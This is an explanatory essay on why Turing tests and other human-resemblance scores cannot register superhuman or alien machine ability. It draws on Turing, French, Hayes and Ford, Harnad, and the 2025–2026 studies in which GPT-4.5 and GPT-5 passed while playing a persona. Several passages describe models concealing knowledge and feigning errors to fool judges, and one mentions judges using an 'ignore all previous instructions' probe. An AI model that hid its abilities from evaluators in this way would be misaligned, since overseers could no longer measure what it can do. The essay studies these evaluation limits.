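# The human-level ceiling of indistinguishability tests, and superhuman or alien ability

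## How tests of resemblance are scored and why the score stops at human level

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with unseen partners and tries to tell which is a person and which is a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too vague to discuss. It is the best-known indistinguishability test, a kind of test that a machine passes when judges cannot tell it from a human, or its work from a human's. Researchers have since built many other scores that rise as a machine's behaviour gets closer to human behaviour. Some use judges, and others use a computer to compare the machine's answers with a file of human ones. All of these can be called resemblance scores.

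The best possible result on these tests is to be just like a person, so the scores cannot separate a machine that matches people from one that could outdo them, and the more able machine often scores lower. This limit hardly mattered while no machine came near human level in open conversation, but it now matters a good deal for judging how much a machine can do. In particular, a resemblance score cannot show whether a machine could give its owner a strategic advantage, which is a lead in ability large enough to prevail over rivals in conflict, business or politics.

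### Judges, distances and caps

Turing began with a parlour game in which a judge questions a hidden man and woman by teleprinter and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would go wrong as often as before. Most later researchers have dropped the roles of man and woman. In their three-party test, a judge questions two witnesses, one human and one machine, and must name the human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the psychologist Cameron Jones and the cognitive scientist Ben Bergen had each judge hold both conversations at once on a split screen and give a verdict after five minutes, or after 15 in a repeat of the study.

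The usual score is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. At 50 percent, or parity, the judge does no better than chance. Turing expected only that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning, which is a win rate of at least 30 percent.

In the two-party version, the judge talks to a single witness and says "human" or "machine". Turing moved towards this format in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a BBC radio discussion of January 1952. He imagined a jury that would judge many times and would sometimes face a real man. The jury could ask anything, and the machine could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes him in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation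 Game*. A machine's pass rate in this format means little unless we know how often the jury accepts real people, since suspicious judges will reject some of them too.

A judge can mistake a person for a computer because the person knows too much. At the first Loebner Prize contest, in Boston in 1991, ten judges ranked eight witnesses from least to most human and then drew a line between the supposed computers and the supposed people. Stuart Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, reports that judges three times put Cynthia Clay, a human witness answering questions about Shakespeare, on the computers' side. At least one did so because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Judges could also give odds instead of a verdict, such as 75 percent for one witness and 25 percent for the other, a refinement described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's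 *The Turing Test*. Odds allow finer statistics, but they still score witnesses on how human they seem.

Other resemblance scores need no judge. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested 18 AI models as possible stand-ins for people in economic simulations. They compared the models with records of people's answers to a US survey on household spending, moves in classic economic games, and choices between job offers in a field experiment. They then measured the distance between each model's spread of answers and the human spread. The human spread is by definition at distance zero from itself, so no model can do better than zero.

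Such a measure leaves out how well a player does, as one of the games shows. A player opens as many of 100 boxes as he likes and earns money for each, but one box holds a bomb, and opening it wipes out the winnings. On average, a player earns most by opening 50. A program that always opened 50 would earn more in the long run than anyone who chose another number, but it would lose marks for resemblance because people's choices vary. In the spending survey, random guessing among the seven options came closer to the human answers than most of the large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) did.

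Saxena and colleagues also computed a score they call a Turing Test. They draw one answer from the model and one from the human data, and the model wins if its answer is more common among people. A tie counts as a win for neither. Suppose people split 50, 30 and 20 percent over three answers. A model that always gives the most popular answer wins half the time, while one random person beats another only 31 percent of the time. So a model can score higher than a person on this test of human likeness by being more conventional. The top score still depends entirely on what people answer, and it would be the same if the most popular answer were wrong.

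There are also scales that set a human result at 100 percent and ignore anything beyond it. These scales have a ceiling by design, meaning a level of ability above which the score stops giving information. Tests that use judges have a ceiling too, but it is less obvious, and showing it requires a short derivation.

### Why any departure from human behaviour costs the machine

Real judges are inconsistent and can hold odd beliefs about computers, so their verdicts reflect more than resemblance. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) defines an ideal score for machine-written text by imagining a judge without these failings. A fair coin toss decides whether the judge receives a response from a human or from the machine. The judge knows exactly how often the human and the machine each produce every possible response, and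 guesses the source.

Write p(x) for the probability that the human produces response x, and q(x) for the probability that the machine does. A response can be anything from a single digit to a whole conversation. The judge's best rule is to say "human" whenever p(x) is the larger and "machine" whenever q(x) is. Following that rule, the judge is right with probability ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)), where Σ means a sum over all possible responses. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them, and p and q each add up to 1. The expression therefore becomes

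accuracy = ½ + ½ d, where d = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

The quantity d is the total variation distance between human and machine behaviour, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities of giving each possible response. It is 0 when human and machine behave alike and 1 when they have no response in common. Hashimoto and colleagues use twice the ideal judge's error rate as their score, which equals 1 − d. This score reaches its maximum of 1 when the two distributions are identical. A judge who sees both witnesses side by side has more information than one who sees a single witness, but at d = 0 that judge can also only guess.

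The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign of each gap, so a machine is penalised as much for being right where people are wrong as for the reverse. The best score is a d of zero, which a machine can get only by matching human behaviour.

Suppose people answer a certain kind of sum correctly 60 percent of the time, and the judge looks only at whether the answer is right. If a machine answers correctly 30 percent of the time, the distance on one sum is 0.3 and the ideal judge is right 65 percent of the time. If the machine also answers correctly 60 percent of the time, the judge is right 50 percent of the time. If it always answers correctly, the distance is 0.4 and the judge is right 70 percent of the time. By this measure, the machine that is always correct is a poorer imitation of a person than the one that is correct 30 percent of the time.

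| Machine's accuracy on the sums | Ideal judge right after one sum | Ideal judge right after ten sums |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 65 percent | 84 percent |
| 60 percent (same as people) | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 90 percent | 65 percent | 88 percent |
| 100 percent | 70 percent | 99.7 percent |

Longer questioning makes every machine easier to detect except one that matches people, and it exposes the faultless machine most. A person who gets each sum right 60 percent of the time will get ten independent sums all right only 0.6 percent of the time (0.6^10). If the judge says "machine" only when all ten answers are right, the judge will always catch the faultless machine and will misjudge only those rare people. Since half of the witnesses are human, the judge is wrong in 0.3 percent of games.

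The ten-sum figure assumes that a person's answers are independent. If six people in ten could do every such sum and the other four could do none, perfect scores would be common among people, and the judge would be right 70 percent of the time, no more often than with one sum. A machine trained to be correct also passes for normal on questions that normal people get right. Alexandre Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, makes this point with English spelling, where even good writers make mistakes and a perfect text can look suspicious.

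### Ceiling and penalties

The ceiling is the mildest of the effects in this example, which are easy to confuse. A designer can program the faultless machine to get four sums in ten wrong at random, much as Turing had the witness give a wrong total in a sample dialogue. The score then returns to the best possible value, but the judge can't tell this machine from one whose real limit is 60 percent. The score stops rising at human level, so it doesn't show whether or how far a machine's ability exceeds that level.

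Without the disguise, a machine with superhuman ability, meaning performance beyond that of the best people, gets a lower score. The penalty begins well below that level, as soon as a machine outperforms the people who set the standard. Human ability can also be penalized, as when Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare counted against her.

A machine can also lose marks without being better than people overall. Suppose people get 60 percent of sums right and, independently, 60 percent of riddles. A machine gets every sum right but only 20 percent of the riddles, so it also averages 60 percent. An ideal judge who asks one question of each kind will still be right 78 percent of the time, because the machine usually gets the sum right and the riddle wrong, which is uncommon among people. This is a penalty for alien ability, meaning effective performance with a mix of strengths and weaknesses unlike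 any person's. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (2003) imagined such a case, a machine as good as Einstein at creating physical theories but hopeless at ordinary language. A Turing test judge has to combine such strengths and weaknesses into one verdict on how human the witness seems.

Turing considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called the objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends him similarly, arguing that passing is good evidence of intelligence and that Turing never claimed failing is evidence of its absence. This defense seems right when the question is whether a machine has any intelligence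 of the human kind, but it doesn't justify using the win rate to measure how much ability the machine has.

### What real judges miss

Human judges fall far short of the ideal judge. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) took 557 pairs of transcripts from a three-party test, each pairing a conversation with a person and one with a machine, and gave software the same task the human judges had faced. The humans had been right 54.58 percent of the time, while GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, was right 89.41 percent of the time. Since no judge can beat the ideal one, GPTZero's score shows that the machines' conversations differed from the human ones much more than the human verdicts suggest. GPTZero also fell short of the ideal, since it was right only 59 percent of the time against ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that two of the language models tested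 as judges identified every time.

Hashimoto and colleagues had also found that human raters can miss a lack of variety. They took a program that writes news headlines and lowered its "temperature", which makes it favour its most probable words. When they scored resemblance only from human ratings of how typical each headline was, it rose from 0.58 to 0.92 on a scale of 0 to 1. They then added the probability of each headline under the program itself, which the raters didn't have and which reveals a narrow repertoire. With this included, lowering the temperature reduced resemblance from 0.53 to 0.26.

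So a machine may differ from humans in many ways, including superhuman ones, and keep a good win rate because nobody thought to check. This reduces the penalty for being unlike a human but doesn't raise the ceiling, since a machine can never score above 50 percent against an ideal judge. Some language models have passed 50 percent with real judges, which means they fitted the judges' idea of a person better than the actual people did, not that they have abilities beyond human level. In UC San Diego's account, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

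### Whose behaviour sets the standard

All the figures for sums depended on the 60 percent, which describes a particular group of people, the reference population. Kabbach argues that Turing meant the average person. Turing reportedly told colleagues at Bell Laboratories in 1943 that he wanted "just a *mediocre* brain", and in the 1952 broadcast he was content for the machine to make spelling mistakes. A nearly omniscient witness would fail such a test. Kabbach borrows the example of an alien robot that has absorbed every library on Earth and is therefore unlike anyone the judge has met.

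The textual case for Kabbach's reading is good but not conclusive, because the 1950 paper uses "average" to describe the judge and calls the human witness just "a man". Kabbach also thought chatbots such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, because their makers want them to be correct. Some models have since passed, but they were instructed to play a fallible character, which tends to support his account of what the test rewards.

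Mathematically, the human standard can be a particular person or group rather than an average person. Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023) illustrate this with painting in *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models*. The standard could be Monet, the impressionists as a group, or the output of a class that teaches students to paint like them. A machine might be undetectable against one of these and obvious against another, so a claim that it has passed is incomplete without the standard used.

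In Feigenbaum's version of the test, the human player is a member of the US National Academy from a field such as astrophysics, computer science or molecular biology, and the judge is another member from the same field. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations and theories, as with a colleague. The two may keep to the jargon of their discipline so that everyday language does not decide the result. Different pairs of members repeat the game to improve the statistics. The machine succeeds if, in one field out of three, the judge cannot reliably pick out the colleague.

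This is a much harder test of reasoning than small talk, and it gives information over a range where the ordinary test's score no longer changes. If the experts get 95 percent of the sums right, an ideal judge can tell them from a machine that scores 60 percent, and that nobody could tell from an average person, 67.5 percent of the time after a single sum. But using experts only raises the ceiling to their level. Feigenbaum conceded that what he called the ultraintelligent computer would "paradoxically" be easy to tell from the elite scientist, because it would be offering sound theories that no human had yet reached. An even more select panel would not remove the ceiling, since superhuman ability is by definition beyond the best people anyone could recruit. A stronger reference population does mean that the judge needs more sums to identify the faultless machine. With experts at 95 percent,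 an ideal judge is right 52.5 percent of the time after one sum and about 70 percent after ten. After a hundred, the figure is back at 99.7 percent.

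## Turing's wrong sum, the seagull test and the aeroplane

Turing's 1950 paper includes a short sample of questions a judge might ask. The witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and solves a simple chess problem after 15 seconds. In between, the judge asks the witness to add 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct total is 105721.

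Turing doesn't comment on the error or say whether the witness is the man or the machine. The slip is convincing, though, because anyone who adds the two numbers column by column and forgets to carry the 1 from the tens to the hundreds will get 105621.

Later in the paper, Turing considers the objection that a judge could unmask a machine just by setting it sums, because of its "deadly accuracy". He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes likely to confuse the judge. A mechanical fault would probably show up as a poor choice of mistake. For example, a total that was out by 38,214 would look odder than a forgotten carry. So the designer has to give the machine a good model of how people get sums wrong, as well as the ability to do arithmetic, but the judge sees only the wrong answers.

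### A very strong objection

Turing considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a man, and called it "very strong". He introduced it by imagining the game reversed. If a man had to pass as a computer, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but that would hardly show that he couldn't think. Turing replied only that the objection need not worry us if a machine does manage to play well.

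The reply depends on the difference between a sufficient condition for something, which guarantees it, and a necessary condition, which it requires. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, gives breathing as an example. Anyone who is breathing spontaneously is alive, but a patient on a ventilator may be alive too. Copeland says that success in the game, similarly, is arguably sufficient for thinking, but it is not necessary.

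So a pass counts in the machine's favour, but a failure is ambiguous. Suppose one machine fails because it loses track of the conversation after two questions, and another fails because it instantly multiplies two ten-digit numbers, which is Turing's example of a routine job for a computer. Both may have a win rate of zero, which leaves out what each machine got right. Someone who checked that in the transcripts could easily see which machine was more capable.

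Turing did not treat human performance as a limit. In the 1950 paper, he granted that some people might outdo a particular machine, but added that another machine might outdo them. In a lecture of about 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that once machines had begun to think, it would probably not take them long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. The imitation game could not have shown that a machine had surpassed people, because it tests only whether a machine can pass for a person.

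Turing had noticed a similar problem with physical abilities. He wrote that the game should not penalise a machine for being unable to shine in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Using typed messages prevents both, but it does not hide fast, exact arithmetic, which is the same sort of advantage as the aeroplane's speed.

### The seagull test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French turns this into a parable about a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, and staying aloft, because clouds and balloons do that for a long time. They also reject having wings and feathers, because penguins have both.

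The philosophers give up on defining flight and agree only that seagulls certainly fly. They then set up two radar screens that show movement in three dimensions, one tracking a real seagull and the other tracking whatever an inventor has brought them. They may run any experiment for as long as they like, but they may look only at the screens. If they can never tell which is the gull, they certify that the machine flies; otherwise, they pass no judgment.

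The seagull test correctly rejects bullets, soap bubbles and snowballs. It also rejects helicopters, jets, bats, beetles, albatrosses and hummingbirds, and perhaps seagulls from other islands. An inventor might protest that dipping as gulls do has nothing to do with flying. The philosophers would agree and say that they had only promised a sufficient condition, which is Turing's reply to the strong objection. They give up a lot with this reply, because their test would never show them that jets fly, let alone that jets fly faster and higher than gulls.

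French also complains that the Turing test doesn't measure degrees of intelligence. Intelligence seems to increase from spiders through sparrows, dogs, monkeys and eight-year-old children to adults, and a good test ought to reflect that roughly. French's scale stops at adult humans, but the complaint also applies to intelligence above that level.

### Flugly the teddy bear

French accepted that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but he doubted that a machine could pass without having lived as a human being. He argued that a well-prepared judge could always catch such a machine with "subcognitive" questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations that people pick up through experience.

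The day before the test, the judge polls a sample of people. In one task they decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word, and they recognise "butter" sooner if they have just seen "bread". In another they rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear or as the surname of a glamorous film star, and how good dry leaves are as hiding places or purses as weapons. The judge then puts the same 50 to 100 questions to both witnesses and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

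French thinks the made-up word "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because it calls to mind "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling. A machine would need associations like ours to give the same answer, and he sees no practical way for it to get them except by living a human life in a human body. He also imagines a being just like us but with eyes on its knees. Its experience of bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways would differ from ours, so enough questions would expose it, and it would fail the test because of a difference that nobody thinks affects intelligence.

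French's scoring rule is weak because real people differ from the average too. Suppose people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and a machine is always 1 point off the average. Over 100 questions, the squared differences from the average add up to about 400 for a typical person and 100 for the machine, so the judge would take the machine for the human. A judge who also knew how much people vary could avoid this mistake, because people are rarely that close to the average on every question.

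Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, soon tested the claim about experience directly by putting some of French's sample questions to a program that had no body and only counted words on web pages. The program used a search engine covering about 350 million pages. To measure how well two terms go together, it took the pages containing one term and calculated the share on which the other appeared within ten words of it.

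For "Flugly", Turney searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu". They appeared near "bear" on 421 of 508,833 pages about teddy bears, near "accountant" on 4 of 21,682 pages that also mentioned a movie, and near "actress" on 1 of 12,216 pages that also contained the word "glamorous". On a scale from 1 to 10, this gave Flugly a rating of 10 as a name for a teddy bear, 2 for an accountant in a W.C. Fields film and 1 for a Hollywood actress, which is the order French had expected. As musical instruments, coconut shells got 10, radios 4 and banana peels 1, which also seems about right.

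Turney's evidence was thin. The single hit for the actress was a page about a milk advertising campaign, where the word "Fluid" happened to be nearby, and he had only an informal survey to show that the ratings were humanlike. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (French and Labiouse, 2001) tried the same method on new questions, and it did badly. The method rated "lawyers as slimeballs" at 1.06, below "lawyers as kangaroos" at 1.17, whereas 26 American undergraduates put slimeballs among the best matches. From 20 common first names, it picked John as the best name for both a father and a mother.

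French and Labiouse added that a better program would not be enough for the machine to pass. A clever judge would try all her questions on the program beforehand, throw out the ones it answered like a person, and keep the rest. The machine would pass only if she had no questions left. This makes the test extremely hard to pass, but it also means the judge asks only about the remaining differences between machines and people, however trivial.

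In 2012, French was still convinced that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have since passed while posing as people, in tests held in 2025 and 2026. Neither has had a body or a childhood. They learned from text, and Turney had already suggested that a lot of subcognitive knowledge is "latent in human writing". So a machine doesn't need human experience to pass the test as researchers run it.

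French could fairly answer that he meant a much more rigorous test than a five- or 15-minute chat with ordinary judges, who don't have polls to draw on. But a stricter test keeps machines out by relying more heavily on things that don't matter to intelligence. French (2012) himself gives the example that if you put your palms together with the middle fingers folded down, you can't separate your ring fingers. A computer without hands might not know this, and he calls the fact "completely irrelevant as regards intelligence".

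His other conclusion was that the test detects human intelligence rather than intelligence in general. This still stands, because it doesn't depend on whether machines can pass. Turney agreed, and thought "a truly alien intellect" would be bound to fail. The models that passed did so by acting like people, so their success is no evidence that the test would detect a capable machine that didn't. By 2012 French wanted researchers to drop the test and work on other challenges, such as programs that discover and prove theorems worth publishing for their mathematics. A program could do that without resembling a mathematician in any other way.

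### Beaks and feathers

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected to the test both as an experiment and as a goal for their field. The experiment is designed to find no difference, since the machine succeeds when the judges fail to find one. Psychology students learn early not to design studies like this, because the judges may simply not have looked hard enough or in the right place.

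If judges are right in 50 games out of 100, their true accuracy is probably between 40 and 60 percent. That estimate applies only to those judges and doesn't show how well a better judge would do. This matters in practice because software does much better than people on the same transcripts.

Hayes and Ford also say that the game cannot measure partial progress, because a player has to be convincing almost all the time. They argue that in Turing's original party game, a man who failed to seem feminine in 10 percent of what he said would almost always lose. If each answer has an independent 10 percent chance of giving him away, he survives ten answers 35 percent of the time and 50 answers only 0.5 percent of the time. The complaint is right about a strict pass or fail, but it applies less to the win rate, which can climb gradually from 10 percent to 50 as programs improve. However, the win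 rate tracks progress towards seeming human, which is of no use to someone trying to build a machine that does better than people.

Hayes and Ford's more serious charge is that the test has no room for "weaker, different, or even stronger forms of intelligence" than the human kind. A dog would never win an imitation game, though dogs clearly have some kind of cognition. A machine with inhuman talents would have to hide them. One program that won the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced to correct it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford thought anyone who took the test seriously as a goal would end up building "an artificial con artist".

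Expert systems, programs that applied specialist knowledge to a single kind of problem, worked well, but people in the field dismissed them as brittle because they could do nothing else. Hayes and Ford point out that nobody makes this complaint about most other machines. They predicted that a collection of such programs would be extremely fast and superhumanly good at some things but strangely inept at others, and that both the strengths and the weaknesses would make it fail the Turing test. Its makers could disguise the strengths, as Turing had suggested for arithmetic, but if the aim is to give people better machines, this is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

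For centuries birds were the best example of flight anyone had, and since nobody knew which of their features mattered, it made sense to copy as many as possible. As late as about 1900, an inventor patented a flying suit covered with feathers. By Hayes and Ford's account, progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and set themselves functional goals. An engineer can measure lift, for example, without comparing it with a bird's. The Wright brothers treated power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability and the control of pitch and yaw as separate problems and solved them one at a time, using box kites, launch catapults and other things no bird has.

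Giving up imitation even helped people understand birds. Engineers worked out the idea of the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by experimenting with artificial flyers. People could recognise an airfoil only after that in a gull's wing, which is too complex and flexible to have suggested the idea.

Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubt that one will ever land on a branch or scoop a swimming fish from the ocean. On French's radar screens, an aeroplane's speed would distinguish it from a seagull just as surely as its clumsiness would. An engineer would judge the two separately, considering the speed an achievement and the clumsiness perhaps not worth fixing.

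The analogy's weak point is that anyone can see an aeroplane has left the ground without needing a theory, but people did not agree in 1950 about what would show that a machine was thinking, and they still don't. Turing's defenders are mostly interested in that question. Hayes and Ford can avoid it because they want useful machines, so they need only ask whether a machine does its particular job.

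### The case for the test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Turing was offering a way to end a tiresome argument. In *Turing's Brainchild*, he compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgment into a result nobody can dispute. In a foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, 2008), he calls the test a "conversation-stopper" and says later contests used it in a way Turing had not intended.

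Dennett also argued that conversation can turn to any subject, so a machine that could answer hard questions well would need many other intelligent abilities. In 1976 the philosopher James Moor had argued similarly that good play in the game would be inductive evidence of thinking rather than a definition of it. This seems the most reasonable way to treat a pass. A pass is a sample of behaviour, and how much evidence it provides depends on how searching the questions were, so five minutes of small talk would provide little.

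In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised the well-known objection that a machine could pass the Turing test without thinking, by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation. Copeland answers that Turing offered a criterion for the actual world, not a definition that must hold in every imaginable one, and that no real computer could store and search such a table. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^1431 possible strings of 1,000 characters, against roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even at one bit of information per character, a common estimate for English, about 10^301 remain.

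The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad defends a much more demanding test. *Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2001) argues that we have no better way of deciding whether anyone else has a mind than by what they do. Harnad imagines nine close friends of 40 years who all turn out to be man-made. Three have the wrong insides, three have insides that work like ours but are made of synthetic materials, and three are biological down to the last molecule. He asks which of them you could safely deprive of their civil rights, and thinks the overwhelming answer is none, because their behaviour over those years was the same evidence we have about everybody else.

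A lifetime of behaviour persuades us here, including everything the friends did with their bodies. Harnad considers fooling 70 percent of people once scientifically meaningless. Although he is one of the test's most committed defenders, he doesn't think typed conversation of any length is enough for a computer that only runs a program. He follows the philosopher John Searle, who pointed out that a person who knew no Chinese could carry out a conversational program by hand and produce perfect Chinese replies without understanding a word. Harnad therefore requires a robot that can do everything people can do in the world.

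Harnad also has the best answer to the complaint that the test only measures human-level ability. He says the limit is deliberate. Most of us could not beat Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Harnad (2008) argues in *The Annotation Game* that this doesn't matter, because "only generic human capacities" are at issue. The test belongs to a science that tries to explain how people do what they do by building something that can do the same. More ability doesn't make a model better for that purpose, and a model of human memory that never forgot anything would be a bad one.

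Harnad separates this science from artificial intelligence, which he says aims to make useful tools, whether or not anyone understands how they work. He defends the human standard only for the science. People who build, buy or play against a chess program want to know how strong it is, and they can find out from its games.

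## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 posing as people, 2025 to 2026

The first machines to pass a controlled three-party Turing test did so by posing as an introverted 19-year-old. The results first came out in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published them in May 2026. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students at their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid study participants. Each person played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness.

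The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played with two sets of instructions, one of which gave the model a persona. The volunteers completed 1,023 games. In a typical game the judge got about four replies from each witness in a little over four minutes, and no reply could be longer than 300 characters.

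| Machine witness | Win rate with students | Win rate with online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 percent | 76 percent | 73 percent |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 percent | 65 percent | 56 percent |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 percent | 47 percent | 38 percent |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 percent | 42 percent | 36 percent |
| ELIZA | 18 percent | 27 percent | 23 percent |
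| GPT-4o without persona | 17 percent | 25 percent | 21 percent |

Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check that their judges weren't just guessing. The judges preferred the real person to ELIZA 77 percent of the time, so they could at least spot a crude program. Some of the passes are still weak. LLaMa's 45 percent with the students counts as a pass because it isn't significantly below 50, but with only 108 games its true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 55 percent. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored well above 50 percent in both groups, so its passes are stronger.

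For the 15-minute repeat, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Over 396 games, the win rates were 59 percent for GPT-5, 56 percent for LLaMa and 17 percent for ELIZA. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was barely statistically significant. It is unclear whether the new model or the extra time caused the fall from GPT-4.5's 73 percent. LLaMa, which played in both versions, fell from 65 to 56 percent among online participants, a drop that could be due to chance.

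### Playing someone who knows less

With or without the persona, the instructions stated that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. They also supplied facts that a human witness would know, such as recent news, what the game looked like on screen, and either what the study paid or which psychology courses were running. The persona instructions added that the model was young and introverted, knew internet culture, used slang and didn't have expansive world knowledge. The software delayed each reply according to the length of the judge's message and of the answer, because a person needs time to read and type.

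So the persona included ignorance and slowness, much like the deliberate mistakes Turing had proposed. It doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without giving the model any new skill. Concealing knowledge may account for only part of the gain, since the persona also changed the model's style and manner. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, but they didn't test its parts separately.

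In an earlier two-party test, Jones and other colleagues used a more explicit disguise. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) quotes the test's instructions to GPT-4, which included "You're pretty bad at math" and said that the model didn't know much and wasn't afraid to admit it. The paper compares this with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in a contest marking 60 years since Turing's death. Judges may have been more forgiving of its limited conversation because they thought they were talking to a child. Such a persona changes the reference population, since a judge who believes it will expect only what a boy could manage.

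Jones and Bergen deny that the instructions undermine the pass. They point out that every program needs instructions, and that people wrote all of ELIZA's behaviour by hand. A developer could also train a model to behave this way without instructions. This seems a fair defence of the claim that the models passed, but it doesn't make the win rate a better measure of ability, because a model trained to hide its knowledge would still be hiding it.

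### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games, such as asking about the witness's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games, and asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 percent. They tested knowledge or reasoning, including knowledge of current events, in only 12 percent. So in most games the judge learned little about how much the witness knew or how well it could reason.

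Questions about human experience worked badly. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models had learned from a great deal of writing about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did so, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. The students asked more logic and mathematics questions than the online participants and were right more often, but they did better with almost every kind of question, so those questions may not explain their higher accuracy.

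When judges explained their verdicts, they mostly mentioned the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Few mentioned knowledge or reasoning, but a witness's lack of knowledge was one of the most accurate reasons for identifying them as human. One judge wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Another chose a witness because they had made an error. Jones and Bergen observe that a language model now has to pretend not to know things that most people don't know if it is to pass as human.

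### Why a machine can seem more human than people

GPT-4.5 could beat real people because it matched the judges' idea of a person more closely than real people did. Suppose judges believe that only people make typing errors, but in a five-minute chat 40 percent of people make one and a machine is programmed to always make one. In 60 percent of games, only the machine makes an error, and the judge picks it as the human. In the other 40 percent, both witnesses make one, and the judge guesses at random. The machine therefore wins 80 percent of games, even though it makes typing errors far more often than people do. A judge who knew the true frequencies would treat a lone typing error as a sign of the machine, and would be right in 80 percent of games.

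Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73 percent of the time, so reversing their verdicts would have identified the real human 73 percent of the time. In the strict sense, the model was easy to distinguish from people, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this could be called a failure of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person could regularly beat another in the same test.

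ELIZA's wins also show how much the verdicts depended on judges' expectations. Judges who took it for a human gave reasons such as "they were sarcastic" and "I don't think AI would be so rude". They expected computers to be polite and helpful, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, was neither. Such expectations can change quickly, so the same machine could later get a different score without any change in its abilities.

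GPT-4.5 outperformed most of the human witnesses at convincing strangers in a short chat that they were talking to a person, a skill that people can misuse. This isn't evidence of superhuman ability, even at this task, because the human witnesses were ordinary volunteers with no tested character to play. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. To show superhuman skill at seeming human, a model would have to beat the best human performers, such as trained actors who had prepared for the game. Even that wouldn't show how good it was at mathematics, strategy or anything else the judges hadn't asked about.

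### What a pass or a fail says about ability

Two comparisons in the table show that the win rate is a poor measure of ability. GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent with the persona and 36 percent without it, although its knowledge and skills were the same. GPT-4o and ELIZA had almost the same score, even though GPT-4o can write computer programs and translate between languages and ELIZA can do neither. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 without the persona did significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges.

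A low score doesn't set an upper limit on what a machine can do. GPT-4o's 21 percent didn't even show the limit of its ability to pass as human, since judges in the earlier two-party test took it for a person 77 percent of the time when it had a persona to play. The two-party format is easier because the judge has no real person to compare the machine with, but the gap is large.

A pass doesn't set an upper limit on a model's ability either. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that a model can do original mathematics, and it then passes while playing the teenager. If models that can do such mathematics and models that can't are equally likely to pass, the chance is still 50 percent. If the models that can do it pass 80 percent of the time and the others pass 50 percent of the time, the chance rises to 62 percent (0.8 divided by 1.3).

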